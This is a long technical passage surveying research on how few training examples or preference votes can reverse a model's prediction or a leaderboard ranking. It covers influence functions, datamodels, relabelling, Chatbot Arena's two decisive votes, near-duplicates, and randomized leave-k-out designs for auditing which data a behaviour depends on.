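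The one-pass algorithm applies sort-and-add to the predicted probability and returns the first set whose removal is estimated to move that probability across the decision threshold. The iterative algorithm starts from that set, estimates the model's parameters without it, recalculates its members' scores and looks for a smaller subset that would still change the prediction. It stops when it can't shrink the set further, after 2.3 passes on average. The table gives the results for the word-count models. A set counts as confirmed if removing it and retraining changed the prediction. The percentages are shares of all test items.

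| Task | Set found | Confirmed, one-pass | Confirmed, iterative | Average size, one-pass | Average size, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 78% | 247 | 151 |
| Essays | 12% | 12% | 11% | 352 | 134 |
| Joy or sadness | 91% | 91% | 91% | 500 | 345 |
| Hate speech | 67% | 65% | 60% | 808 | 415 |
| Tweets | 99% | 98% | 91% | 345 | 177 |

The iterative algorithm finds much smaller sets, but a few are too small to change the prediction when removed. This happened more often with BERT features, where the algorithm found sets for 90% of tweets and retraining confirmed 68%. The average set is between 1% and 4% of the training data, well above the three or four items that would worry someone auditing preference data. But many predictions needed only tens of removals, and a few needed just one.

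In one of these cases, the model wrongly classed a review as negative, although it praised a film that "manages to transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing a single training review, which complained of "an overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have reversed the prediction. The two reviews share little beyond a couple of words. In another case, one training essay about the mood of a memoir kept an essay about a brave cyclist from getting its A.

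Nearly every essay prediction has some support set, because removing all of the roughly 10,500 training essays graded below an A would make the model predict an A for almost anything. The low figure for essays therefore doesn't show that the other 88% of predictions were robust. The algorithm failed to find a set for them partly because it adds up changes in probability, and probabilities move slowly near 0 and 1. At a probability of 0.99, a shift of $\delta$ in the log-odds changes the probability by only about $0.0099\,\delta$. A straight-line estimate gives 49 as the shift needed to reach 0.5, but the true figure is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. As a result, the one-pass algorithm tends to overstate the support size of confident predictions, or to find no set at all. The iterative algorithm can't help when the first pass finds no set, since it only shrinks sets already found.

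Even so, Yang, Jain and Wallace found many moderately or highly confident predictions with small support sets. Confidence and support size were correlated, but neither was a good substitute for the other. In the toy examples, the model was almost certain about the mushrooms and almost undecided about the compliment, yet the support sizes were similar, at 3 and 4. Confidence measures how far a prediction is from the threshold, not how many training examples would have to be removed to flip it.

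### An exact search for one kind of model

Both algorithms rank items by their individual scores, so masking can mislead them. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solved this problem for regressions that estimate a single slope. For a line through the origin, the exact fall in the slope after dropping a set $S$ is a ratio:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i}{T-\sum_{i\in S} c_i}$$

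Here $w_i$ is the point's $x$ value times its residual, $c_i$ is $x_i^2$, and $T$ is the sum of $c_i$ over all the data. The numerator is the sum of $w_i$ over the dropped points, and the denominator is the sum of $c_i$ over the points that remain. Their algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the size of the fall and selects the $k$ points with the largest values of $w_i+\eta c_i$. It then calculates the actual fall from dropping those points, uses that as the next guess, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

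This works on the eight points where ranking and rescoring both failed earlier. Each A has $w=5$ and $c=25$, each B has $w=11$ and $c=1$, and the Cs have negative $w$. With $\eta=0$ the algorithm picks both Bs, which lowers the slope by 22/54, or 0.41. With $\eta=0.41$ each A scores 15.2 and each B 11.4, so it picks both As, which lowers the slope by 10/6, or 1.67. The next round picks the As again, so the search ends, with the slope at −0.67. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the final set is always the best of its size, so if removing it doesn't change the conclusion, removing any other set of that size won't either.

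The same method finds the worst set for a prediction from such a model, since the prediction is the slope multiplied by a known number. When the regression includes other variables, the method is exact only if the adjustments for them stay fixed. Logistic regression and neural networks have no such formula, so the search still relies on approximation or retraining.

### Learning from 300,000 retrained networks

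*Datamodels*, by Ilyas, Park and colleagues, replaced the influence formula with a very large number of retrainings. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained 300,000 small neural networks, each on a different random half of the training images. For every test image they recorded each network's margin, meaning its raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from which training images were present:

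$$\text{margin}(S') \approx w_0+\sum_{i\in S'} w_i$$

This regression is the datamodel of that test image. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much training image $i$ helps, and a penalty pushes many of the weights to zero. The same networks work for every test image, so studying more predictions doesn't require training more networks. A machine with eight A100 chips can train 40,000 networks a day, so training them all takes about a week.

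Random halves have an advantage when items are redundant. Suppose again that any one of three mushroom comparisons is enough to teach the refusal. Removing one from the full dataset has no effect. But in a random half, the other two are both missing a quarter of the time, and then the model learns the refusal only if the third is present. Each comparison therefore gets a weight of about a quarter of the whole effect, and all three stand out.

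To estimate support sizes, Ilyas and colleagues chose 300 test images at random. For each one, they removed the 10 training images with the largest weights, then the top 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, training 20 networks each time. They then estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. Removing that many training images caused misclassification on average for only 67% of the test images, so they enlarged every set by 20%, which raised the figure to 92%.

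About half of the test images had an estimated support size of 250 or less, which is 0.5% of the training set. (The paper's introduction gives under 200 instead of 250.) For a fifth of the test images, the estimate was under 40. These sets came from a search, so the true support sizes may be smaller.

Random removal has far less effect. The researchers tried removing random images from the test image's class, and images chosen by influence functions or visual similarity. Even the best of these methods required removing more than 600 images to change a fifth of the predictions. Networks trained on a random 10% of the data, with 45,000 images missing, still classified 71.6% of test images correctly, compared with 93% for networks trained on all of it. The influence functions in this comparison covered only the last layer of the network, so the result is weak evidence about more complete versions.

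A later paper, *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, used an existing image model to pick training images similar to the test image. This rivalled or outperformed methods that need up to 300,000 networks, with a fraction of the compute.

### Changing labels instead of removing items

Changing the labels of training examples can reverse a prediction with fewer examples than removing them. Ilyas and colleagues found that, for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, mislabelling 35 chosen training images was enough to reverse the prediction, about a seventh of the number of removals. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found a similar difference for logistic regression. On loan applications, film reviews and hate speech, their relabelling sets were about 5 to 8 times smaller than those the iterative removal algorithm found.

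Their method uses an influence function for changed labels. In preference data, removing a comparison with margin $m$ takes away its pull of $1-\sigma(m)$, which is tiny for the mushroom comparisons. Reversing its label also adds a pull of $\sigma(m)$ in the opposite direction, so the total change is 1 whatever the margin. Relabelling scores therefore don't shrink as the model learns a comparison, and they could help find behaviours that rest on few comparisons when removal scores are too small to show them.

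The predicted size of the effect is still unreliable. In the mushroom example, the formula predicts that reversing all three labels would lower the margin by 125, but it would fall by only 10, from 5 to −5. Overestimating the effect produces sets that are too small, which may be why retraining confirmed fewer of them. Yang, Xu and Yu found a relabelling set for every film review, but only 72% or 73% of those sets changed the prediction after retraining. About half of the sets for essays did.

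They also tested whether the sets point to real labelling errors by deliberately mislabelling 1,000 of the 9,632 training items for hate speech. The model then classified a harmless test sentence, "We will never forget their heroism", as hate speech. The search traced this to a single training item, "TRUTH NO LIE", which they had mislabelled. When they raised the share of wrong labels from 0 to 30%, the average number of labels that had to be changed to reverse a prediction fell clearly, while accuracy hardly changed. A developer who monitored only accuracy wouldn't have noticed that the model had become more fragile.

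### Removal as a standard test

By 2026, removing training items and retraining had become a standard way to compare attribution methods. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) describe a typical version in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. They choose 50 or 100 test items that the model classifies correctly. For each one, they remove the training items that a method ranks highest and retrain from scratch. They then count how many of the test items the new models get wrong. They repeat this with progressively larger removals and use random removal as a baseline. Ignoring variation between training runs, the share of errors after $k$ removals is a lower bound on the share of predictions with a support size of $k$ or less.

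Their own method chooses training examples one at a time, based on how much each adds to the information about the prediction that the earlier choices already provide. This avoids counting near-duplicates twice. The method did best on two image datasets. On a language task with BERT, however, an influence function did better when only a few examples were removed, which is the case that matters most for small support sets.

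A method can do well on this test without finding the true cause of a behaviour. Tailor and colleagues also planted 50 altered images per class in CIFAR-10, each with a small pattern in the corner and a wrong label, so that networks learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. They then checked how many of the 50 responsible images each method ranked in its top 50. Their method found all of them and simple similarity found 98.5%, but influence functions found only 5.8%. The attribution method TRAK found 0.9%, no better than chance, though it had nearly matched their method in the removal test on the same dataset. One possible reason is that the networks had learned the planted images so well that the gradients for those images had almost vanished, as in the mushroom example.

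### When there are several support sets

Yang, Jain and Wallace point out that a prediction may have several distinct support sets, and that the random seed used in training may affect which one a search returns. This makes a decision harder to contest. When a prediction rests on a narrow majority, as the compliments did, a search picks one of many equally small sets more or less arbitrarily. Showing that the examples in that set are mislabelled is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems if the rest of the majority is labelled correctly.

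The number of support sets also helps explain why a support size is small. Thin coverage, as with the mushrooms, may leave only one set of the smallest size, while a narrow majority leaves a great many. To tell these cases apart, an auditor can repeat the search without allowing the first set's items to be removed. If the new search finds another set of about the same size, the behaviour probably depends on a close balance, and checking a few labels won't show whether it is justified. If it finds no such set, the first set's items are worth reading carefully.

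### From one prediction to a behaviour

Each CIFAR-10 test image had its own support set, so removing 250 training examples to change one prediction may leave most others unchanged. A behaviour such as refusing to identify mushrooms covers many prompts, and removing its support set has to change enough of the answers at once. That set could therefore be much larger than the support set for any single answer. It could also be small if the same three comparisons taught the refusal for every prompt.

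The scores themselves extend easily. If the behaviour is the average of a smooth score over $Q$ prompts, an item's influence on it is the average of its influences on the individual prompts:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}s_{i,q}$$

An item that encourages refusal on half the prompts and discourages it equally on the other half correctly gets a score of zero. Datamodels can be extended in the same way because their regression can predict any measured quantity, as *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) notes.

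Ranking training items by average influence can mislead when a behaviour is defined by a threshold on a rate. Suppose the behaviour is refusing at least half of all mushroom questions, and a chatbot refuses 104 of 200. Each question has a margin that is positive when the chatbot refuses. The margin is 0.5 for five of the refusals, 3 for the other 99, and −3 for the 96 questions it answers. Removing item X would lower every margin by 0.1, and removing item Y would lower only the five margins of 0.5, by 1 each. The average margin falls by 0.1 without X and by 0.025 without Y, so the ranking puts X first. But removing X changes no answers, while removing Y cuts the refusals to 99, which is below half.

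One remedy is to score a smooth version of the count, such as the sum of $\sigma(\text{margin}/0.5)$ over the prompts, which gives the most weight to prompts near the threshold. The estimated fall is then 1.97 refusals for Y and 0.29 for X, which ranks them correctly.

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, ran a removal test over many questions at once. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 worked maths problems and selected 2,000 test questions that it answered correctly in all three training runs. They added up each training item's scores over those questions, removed between 500 and 3,000 of the highest-scoring items, retrained, and measured the share of questions the model now got wrong. They used each removal for all the questions, so testing six removal sizes with three runs each took 18 training runs, rather than the 36,000 needed to test every question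 separately.

Their method beat LoGra, another attribution method, on the maths questions. On a second task, following instructions, the methods differed clearly only after at least 5,000 of the 20,000 training items were removed. Removals that large are weak evidence about small support sets. The comparison also didn't include random removal, so it doesn't separate the effect of removing particular items from the effect of having less data.

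Adding up scores can also select too many items of the same kind. Tailor and colleagues averaged scores over 500 test images to choose small training sets for CIFAR-10. Training on 500 random images gave 30.8% accuracy, while training on 500 images chosen by influence functions gave only 23.2%, largely because too many of them came from some classes. Choosing equal numbers from each class helped a good deal. This experiment tested whether the chosen images were sufficient, not whether they were necessary. A set chosen for removal could still have the same fault, with many items that affect the same few prompts and none that affect the rest.

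The result also depends on the choice of prompts. In the mushroom example, removing item Y ends the behaviour by changing five borderline answers, and another 200 questions might have different borderline cases or none. An auditor can guard against this by using half of the prompts to choose which items to remove and the other half to measure the refusal rate after retraining. Removing the same number of randomly chosen comparisons on similar subjects then shows how much of the change comes from the particular items chosen.

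## Two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot leaderboards use the same kind of data as preference tuning, but a laptop can refit one in seconds, which makes checking how many comparisons decide the result much easier. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on models from 2024 and earlier, and found that removing two votes changed which model came first.

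### From votes to suspects

The leaderboard gives each model $i$ a score $\theta_i$. The scores are fitted to make the observed votes most probable under the Bradley–Terry model, which is a logistic regression with one coefficient per model. Chatbot Arena counts each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss, and Huang and colleagues do the same. Once one model's score is fixed at zero, the regression has a single best solution, so any difference in the scores after a refit comes from the removed votes.

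They ask whether removing a small fraction of the votes can change which models are in the top $k$. The set changes only if a model outside it overtakes a model inside it, so among $M$ models there are $k(M-k)$ pairs to check. For first place, this means comparing the leader with each of the others. The search starts with the pair whose scores are closest and stops at the first reversal.

For each pair, they use AMIP, the sort-and-add method from the economic studies, to find the votes that most affect the gap between the two scores. These can be votes between any two models. If vote $n$ is between models $a$ and $b$, removing it changes the scores by approximately

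$$-H^{-1}x_n\,(y_n-p_n)$$

where $x_n$ has a 1 for $a$, a −1 for $b$ and zeros elsewhere, $y_n$ is 1 if $a$ won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ is the fitted probability that $a$ would win. The Hessian $H$ grows with the number of votes, so a single vote has less effect on a model that has many. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of $p_n(1-p_n)$, which doesn't follow from the likelihood and would understate the importance of surprising votes.)

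The last step is to drop the selected votes and refit. Checking both the top one and the top five on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop.

### Nine rankings

Huang and colleagues applied the method to seven sets of judgements about AI models and two sets of sports results. One of the AI rankings, MT-bench, uses 80 questions designed to test reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. The others use prompts from the public. In two of the AI rankings, a language model cast the votes instead of people. The table shows how many results they dropped to change first place.

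| Ranking | Total results | Dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 0.0035% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | over 34,000 | 9 | under 0.03% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 30,000 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | about 10,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,069 | 61 | 0.25% |
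| MT-bench, AI judge | over 2,100 | 40 | under 2% |
| ATP men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Refitting confirmed all nine changes. The counts are upper bounds on the support size, because masking could hide a smaller set. Huang and colleagues didn't rescore the votes after each removal, since they only wanted to show that small sets exist.

Lower positions on Chatbot Arena were often just as fragile. With human judges, one vote changed the top ten and three votes changed the top five, though changing the top three took 29 votes.

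Neither human nor AI rankings were consistently easier to change. On Chatbot Arena, changing first place took fewer human votes than AI votes, but changing the top three took more human votes (29) than AI votes (24). On MT-bench, the human ranking was harder to change.

Basketball games aren't decided by votes that could be mistaken, so the basketball result shows that a ranking can depend on very few games even when every outcome is recorded correctly.

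### The two votes

In one vote, a user asked how to make Python classes that others could install with the tool pip. GPT-4-0125-preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, gave a full set of steps with code. Vicuna-13b, a much smaller model in 22nd place, gave a shorter outline that broke off in the middle of a word. The user preferred Vicuna's answer. In the other vote, a student wanted ideas for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4 listed compilers, memory allocators and other projects well suited to C++. StripedHyena-Nous-7b, in 45th place, listed mostly general AI applications, and the student preferred its list.

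The paper contradicts itself about which model gained from removing the two votes. In some passages, GPT-4-0125-preview is in first place before the removal. But that model lost both of the removed votes, and removing a model's losses can only help it. First place must therefore have passed from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview, which matches the appendix that describes the votes.

In an earlier version of the study, which left out ties, GPT-4-0125-preview started in first place. Dropping nine of its wins over GPT-4-1106-preview moved it to second. So the initial leader seems to have depended on how the study counted ties.

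The two votes may have been mistakes. Huang and colleagues gave both pairs of answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, which chose GPT-4's answer each time and rated the difference 4.5 and 5 on a five-point scale. They showed it GPT-4's answer first both times, which may have favoured that answer, but the answers they print make its verdict easy to believe. In *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026), Broderick says the users may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

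The search was likely to pick votes that look like mistakes, because it ranks upsets highly. If the fitted scores give the stronger model a 90% chance of winning, a loss has a pull of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. Upsets aren't necessarily errors, since the same scores predict that the weaker model will win one vote in ten. The fit also ignores the text of the answers, so any other loss by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13b would have had exactly the same influence. Correcting these two votes would change the leader, but so would correcting others like them. An auditor who corrects only the upsets that hurt one model biases the ranking in its favour.

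### How close the top two were

The top two models were practically tied, so either could have come first. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) explains that scores usually change smoothly with the data, but a ranking jumps when two scores cross, so it can be unstable even when the scores are very stable.

The reply is right for Chatbot Arena, and another experiment by Huang and colleagues lets us estimate how close the tie was. They removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the leader changed in 23% of the runs. When they removed 0.1%, it changed in 3%. If votes are independent, removing a random fraction $f$ typically shifts the gap between two scores by about $\sqrt{f}$ standard errors, which is 0.1 for $f = 1\%$. A shift of that size would reverse the order 23% of the time if the lead were about 0.07 standard errors, and the runs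 with 0.1% removed imply a lead of about 0.06. Both estimates are so far below the usual significance threshold of 1.96 that these votes contained almost no evidence about which GPT-4 model was better.

In the other eight rankings, the leader stayed first in all 100 runs that each removed a random 1% of the data. Huang and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that random and worst-case removal test different things, but a near-tie can also pass the random test. A lead of 0.3 standard errors, which is far from significant, would hold in all 100 runs about 87% of the time.

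The gap between the top scores also explains much of the contrast with MT-bench, where the share of votes needed was almost 800 times as large. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because its judges were experts, mostly graduate students, and its carefully designed questions produced clearer winners. Ties were less common on MT-bench, at 23% of votes against 31% on Chatbot Arena. But expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because the MT-bench ranking was also far more robust than Chatbot Arena's when an AI did the judging. According to LMSYS (2023), the group behind both benchmarks, the MT-bench votes covered only six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, an early open model. With so few models of such different strengths, the top two scores were less likely to be close.

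Huang and colleagues tested the effect of close rivals directly by removing their votes. Without the votes involving GPT-4-1106-preview, changing the Chatbot Arena leader took 38 votes instead of two. Without the leader's four closest rivals, it took 63, or 0.1% of the original votes. This isn't really comparable with MT-bench's 2.7%, because each model takes part in a smaller share of the votes when there are more models. MT-bench has six models, so the average one takes part in a third of all votes, or about 1,100, and the 92 votes needed to change the leader are about 8% of those. Chatbot Arena had at least 45 models, so the average one took part in at most 2,550 votes, and 63 is about 2.5% of that. On this rough reckoning, close rivals and the number of models account for most of the 800-fold difference between the two benchmarks, and the judges, the questions and everything else account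 for the remaining factor of about three.

Liang and colleagues propose reporting more than one possible winner when scores are nearly tied. The analyst chooses $\varepsilon$, a limit on how far changes in the data might move the whole list of scores. When only two models are in contention, the method names both if the gap between their scores is below $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$. If the scores then change by less than $\varepsilon$, the old and new answers still share at least one model. Confidence intervals give a similar warning, and LMArena, which now runs Chatbot Arena, includes them in its ranking software.

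Huang and colleagues answer that confidence intervals assume the votes are independent random draws from the population of interest. On a public website, one person may cast many votes, and users choose their own prompts. A lead could therefore be statistically significant and still depend on a small group of unusual votes, as the Oregon Medicaid result did. That is a good reason to run both checks, but first place on Chatbot Arena isn't an example of such a lead, since an ordinary confidence interval would already have shown that the top two models were indistinguishable.

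### What carries over to reward models

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who wasn't involved in the study, told MIT News that seeing how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model might encourage more thoughtful data collection. Huang and colleagues didn't tune a language model, however. Reward models use the same Bradley–Terry likelihood as the leaderboard, but they differ from it in an important way, so the result may not apply directly to preference tuning.

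*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares Chatbot Arena with the preference data used to train reward models. By 2024 Chatbot Arena had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, over 26,000 per model. In preference data, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so there are $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, far fewer than the roughly $N\log N$ needed to estimate a separate score for each. A reward model therefore has to predict scores from the text, with parameters that all responses share.

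Despite this difference, the opening compliment, preferred 103 times to 100, had a narrow lead like the one between the two GPT-4s. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order to be useful for picking the best one. A few comparisons can reverse that order when it is close, just as two votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena.

The figure of two votes in 57,477 doesn't apply to reward models. A careless vote about Python packaging affects a model's overall score on a leaderboard, but in a reward model it might mainly affect answers about Python, or answers that break off early, depending on how the network generalises. The Chatbot Arena result also doesn't show what happens when a behaviour rests on few comparisons, because both GPT-4s were in many contests, while the mushroom question had only three comparisons.

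Influence scores may also be worse at finding the decisive comparisons in a reward model. A leaderboard fits thousands of votes with only one number per model, so it can't fit an individual upset, and the upset's pull stays at 0.9. But a reward model with millions of parameters can learn that this particular Vicuna answer beat this particular GPT-4 answer. The comparison's influence score then shrinks towards zero, as it did for the mushrooms.

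Refitting is also less conclusive. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that the variance of their rewards for the same response averaged more than 4. Some of that variance may only reflect each model's arbitrary zero point for rewards. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring performance on a benchmark, RewardBench 2. Across five random seeds, the overall score varied by about 0.011, but the score on Ties, a section that tests subtle preferences, varied by 0.072. With the seed fixed, the variation on Ties fell to 0.008.

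So a reward model's near-ties can flip even when the data doesn't change. Suppose removing two comparisons shifts a behaviour by a tenth of its standard deviation across training runs. A researcher would have to train about 800 models with the two comparisons and 800 without them for that shift to be twice its standard error.

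## A thousand retrained models and the effect of near-duplicates

Testing one small set of comparisons by retraining can take hundreds of models. If each model is trained on a random subset of the data, the same batch of models can be used to test every item in the dataset, as was done for the datamodels of CIFAR-10. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) applied this design to a language model small enough to retrain a thousand times. They planted near-duplicates in the training data and found that the influence of each copy fell to about a third of the usual level, even though the model learned the duplicated answers better than the others.

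### One thousand random halves

Meeus and colleagues started with GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters already trained to predict text, and trained it further on records from Natural Questions, a collection of questions with reference answers. They used 1,500 records, of which 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 questions in five versions each. One version had the true answer, and each of the other four had that answer with one token (a word or part of a word) replaced by a random token. They trained 1,000 copies of the model, including each record in each copy's training data with a probability of one half.

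The influence of record $i$ on record $t$ is then a difference between two averages:

$$I(i \to t) = \text{mean loss on } t \text{ without } i \;-\; \text{mean loss on } t \text{ with } i$$

About 500 models contribute to each average. When $i$ and $t$ are the same record, the result is the record's self-influence, which is how much training on it helps the model predict it. Meeus and colleagues computed all 2.25 million influences. They also trained a model on all 1,500 records, asked it each question, and used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how closely its answer overlapped with the true one.

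| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.495 |
| Overlap with the true answer | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second-largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

According to one duplicated record, a fish wholesaler named Lee Lantz invented the name "Chilean Seabass" in 1977. The trained model reproduced most of the answer, including the two names Lantz had considered first, but attributed the name to a John L. L. Smith in the 1960s. For a unique record about the quarterback Brett Favre's retirement, the model generated a different, made-up story. It had learned much more of the seabass record, but ranking by self-influence would have put that record well below the Favre one.

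Meeus and colleagues plot an example in which the five largest influences on a duplicated record came from the record itself and its four altered copies. They also used this pattern to find duplicates that nobody had added deliberately. They trained 1,000 image classifiers on random halves of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and looked for images with two almost equally strong influences. The closest pair had influences of 0.6681 and 0.6680, and the two images looked nearly identical. The next five cases were also near-duplicates.

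### Why each copy looks unimportant

A toy model, which isn't from the paper, shows how far redundancy can hide a comparison. Suppose a dataset contains $m$ comparisons, any one of which would be enough to teach a behaviour, and each training run keeps each comparison with probability $p$. The behaviour is missing only if the run drops all $m$, so it appears with probability

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

Now take one of these comparisons. Runs that keep it always show the behaviour. Runs that drop it show the behaviour unless they also drop the other $m-1$. The difference between the two rates is the comparison's measured influence:

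$$1-\big[1-(1-p)^{m-1}\big] = (1-p)^{m-1}$$

The table gives the results for random halves, where $p = 0.5$.

| Sufficient comparisons ($m$) | Runs that show the behaviour | Influence of each comparison | Effect of removing one from the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0 |

Removing one comparison from the full data has no effect once $m$ is 2 or more, however many runs the researcher averages. Statisticians know this effect from regression as masking. It happens because removing an item takes away only the information unique to it and leaves whatever it shares with other items in the data, as *Integrated Influence* (2025) describes in general terms. Training on random halves works better, as it did for the datamodels, but a random half rarely leaves out nine other supporters at once.

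For five versions of a record, the toy model predicts that self-influence should fall to 0.06 of its usual value. Meeus and colleagues measured a fall to 0.35, so the near-duplicates were only partial substitutes. A small extension of the model gives a rough idea of how partial. Suppose each further version in the training data lowers the loss by a fraction $q$ of what the previous one did. The self-influence of a record with four near-duplicates, relative to a unique record, is then

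$$\left(\frac{1+q}{2}\right)^4$$

With $q=0$ this is 1/16, as before, and with $q=1$ there is no redundancy. The measured 0.35 corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.54, so a second version still helped about half as much as the first. A loss can keep falling long after the model has learned the gist of an answer, but a behaviour with a threshold, such as refusing at least half of all mushroom questions, might stop changing sooner and so fit the original toy model better.

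Near-duplicates can strengthen a model's memory of a passage even when many of their tokens differ. In an earlier experiment in *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) hid unusual 100-token passages in books, trained a model on the books, and tested whether its predictions revealed which passages it had seen. When each passage appeared once, the test picked the seen passage over an unseen one 59% of the time. Ten exact copies raised this to 90%, ten versions that differed in four tokens raised it to 87%, and ten that differed in 32 tokens raised it to 68%. Many developers remove exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, but such a filter can miss versions like these. Near-duplicates also occur naturally. In the Pile, a widely used training corpus, almost 30% of the duplicated passages that Shilov and colleagues examined also had at least one version with four or fewer tokens changed.

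### How rarely random removal finds a small support set

A developer might try to find fragile behaviours by removing a random tenth of the comparisons, retraining, and checking whether any behaviour has disappeared. Any one of the three mushroom comparisons is enough to produce the refusal, so it disappears only if the removed tenth includes all three. The chance of that is $0.1^3$, or one in 1,000. The developer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the refusal disappear at least once.

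Random removal is much better at exposing a narrow majority. When a random tenth of the comparisons is missing, the 103-to-100 majority for compliments becomes a minority in about 23% of runs, because removing any one of millions of different sets of four comparisons would reverse it. A behaviour that survives many random removals may therefore still depend on a few comparisons, especially if they cover a subject that appears nowhere else.

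Removing more data in each run makes it more likely that all three mushroom comparisons are missing at once. If each run drops half of the comparisons, this happens in one run out of eight. The next step is to work out which of the 50,000 missing comparisons are responsible. If training involved no chance, a run without the refusal would rule out every comparison it included, because any one of the three would have taught the refusal. Each such run therefore rules out about half of the remaining candidates. Starting from 100,000 comparisons, about 17 of these runs would leave the three responsible ones and, on average, fewer than one other. Since only one run in eight lacks the refusal, that means about 136 runs in total.

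The same search would take about 5,000 runs if each run dropped only a tenth of the data. With ten supporters instead of three, even dropping random halves would be impractical, since it would take over 17,000 runs. All of these figures are optimistic because training runs vary, and a refusal that disappears by chance would wrongly rule out the real supporters.

A better leave-k-out test starts with a guess about which comparisons to remove and treats similar ones as a group. If each run included or excluded all five versions of a question together, the test would measure their combined influence, and the versions left in the data could no longer hide the effect of removing one. The test could also group comparisons by labelling day or by annotator. Grouping by annotator would directly test whether one person's judgements created a behaviour.

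### Varying the share of data that each run keeps

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, varied $p$ because no single value suits every behaviour. They trained image classifiers on data with planted examples that taught the networks to misclassify a particular test image. Randomly removing up to half of the training data had no visible effect on that mistake. The mistake depended on the amount of data only when a network trained on between about 10% and 50% of the full set, and nobody could have known that range in advance.

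In the toy model, keeping less data makes redundant comparisons visible. With ten sufficient comparisons and $p=0.5$, only about one model in 1,000 lacks the behaviour, so there is almost nothing to compare. With $p=0.1$, 35% of models lack it and each comparison has an influence of 0.39. The share of models that show the behaviour, $R$, also gives an estimate of the number of supporters:

$$m = \frac{\ln(1-R)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

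If 65% of models show the behaviour when each keeps a tenth of the data, then $m$ is about 10.

Using several values of $p$ also tests the assumption that any one comparison is enough. Suppose instead that the model needs all three mushroom comparisons to learn the refusal. With random halves, each comparison's influence is then 0.25, the chance that a run keeps the other two. The influence would also be 0.25 if any one of the three were enough, even though the support size is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. When each run keeps 90% of the data, the influence is 0.81 if all three are needed and 0.01 if any one is enough.

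Intermediate cases show a similar pattern. Any three of the six identical comparisons from the start are enough to teach the refusal, so it appears in 66% of runs that keep half of the data and 10% of runs that keep a fifth. No value of $m$ in the simple formula fits both figures, because the value that gives 66% for the first gives 29% for the second. The steeper drop shows that the model needs more than one of these comparisons to learn the refusal.

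Lin and colleagues combine the runs in one regression. For each run they pick a probability $p$ from a fixed list, include each training item with that probability, train the model and record the behaviour. They code an included item as $1/p$ and an excluded one as $-1/(1-p)$, up to a constant scale factor. This code averages zero for every $p$, so an item isn't credited with an effect merely because some runs had more data. The fit then sets most items' weights to zero, and each remaining weight estimates that item's average effect across the values of $p$.

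When $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. In the toy model it comes to

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^{m-1}\,dp = \frac{1}{m}$$

Each of ten interchangeable comparisons therefore scores 0.1, compared with 0.002 from random halves and 0 from removing it from the full data. The reciprocal of the score is the number of supporters. But each comparison also scores $1/m$ if the model needs all $m$ of them, so averaging loses the information that distinguishes the two cases. The results for each $p$ are therefore worth keeping as well.

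If only $k$ of the $N$ training items matter, the method of Lin and colleagues needs a number of runs proportional to $k\log N$, which grows slowly with the size of the dataset. The method therefore suits thin coverage, where $k$ is small. It needs many more runs for a narrow majority, where $k$ is much larger because every comparison on both sides matters a little. It can also measure groups and the items inside them together, for example a contributor and that person's individual records.

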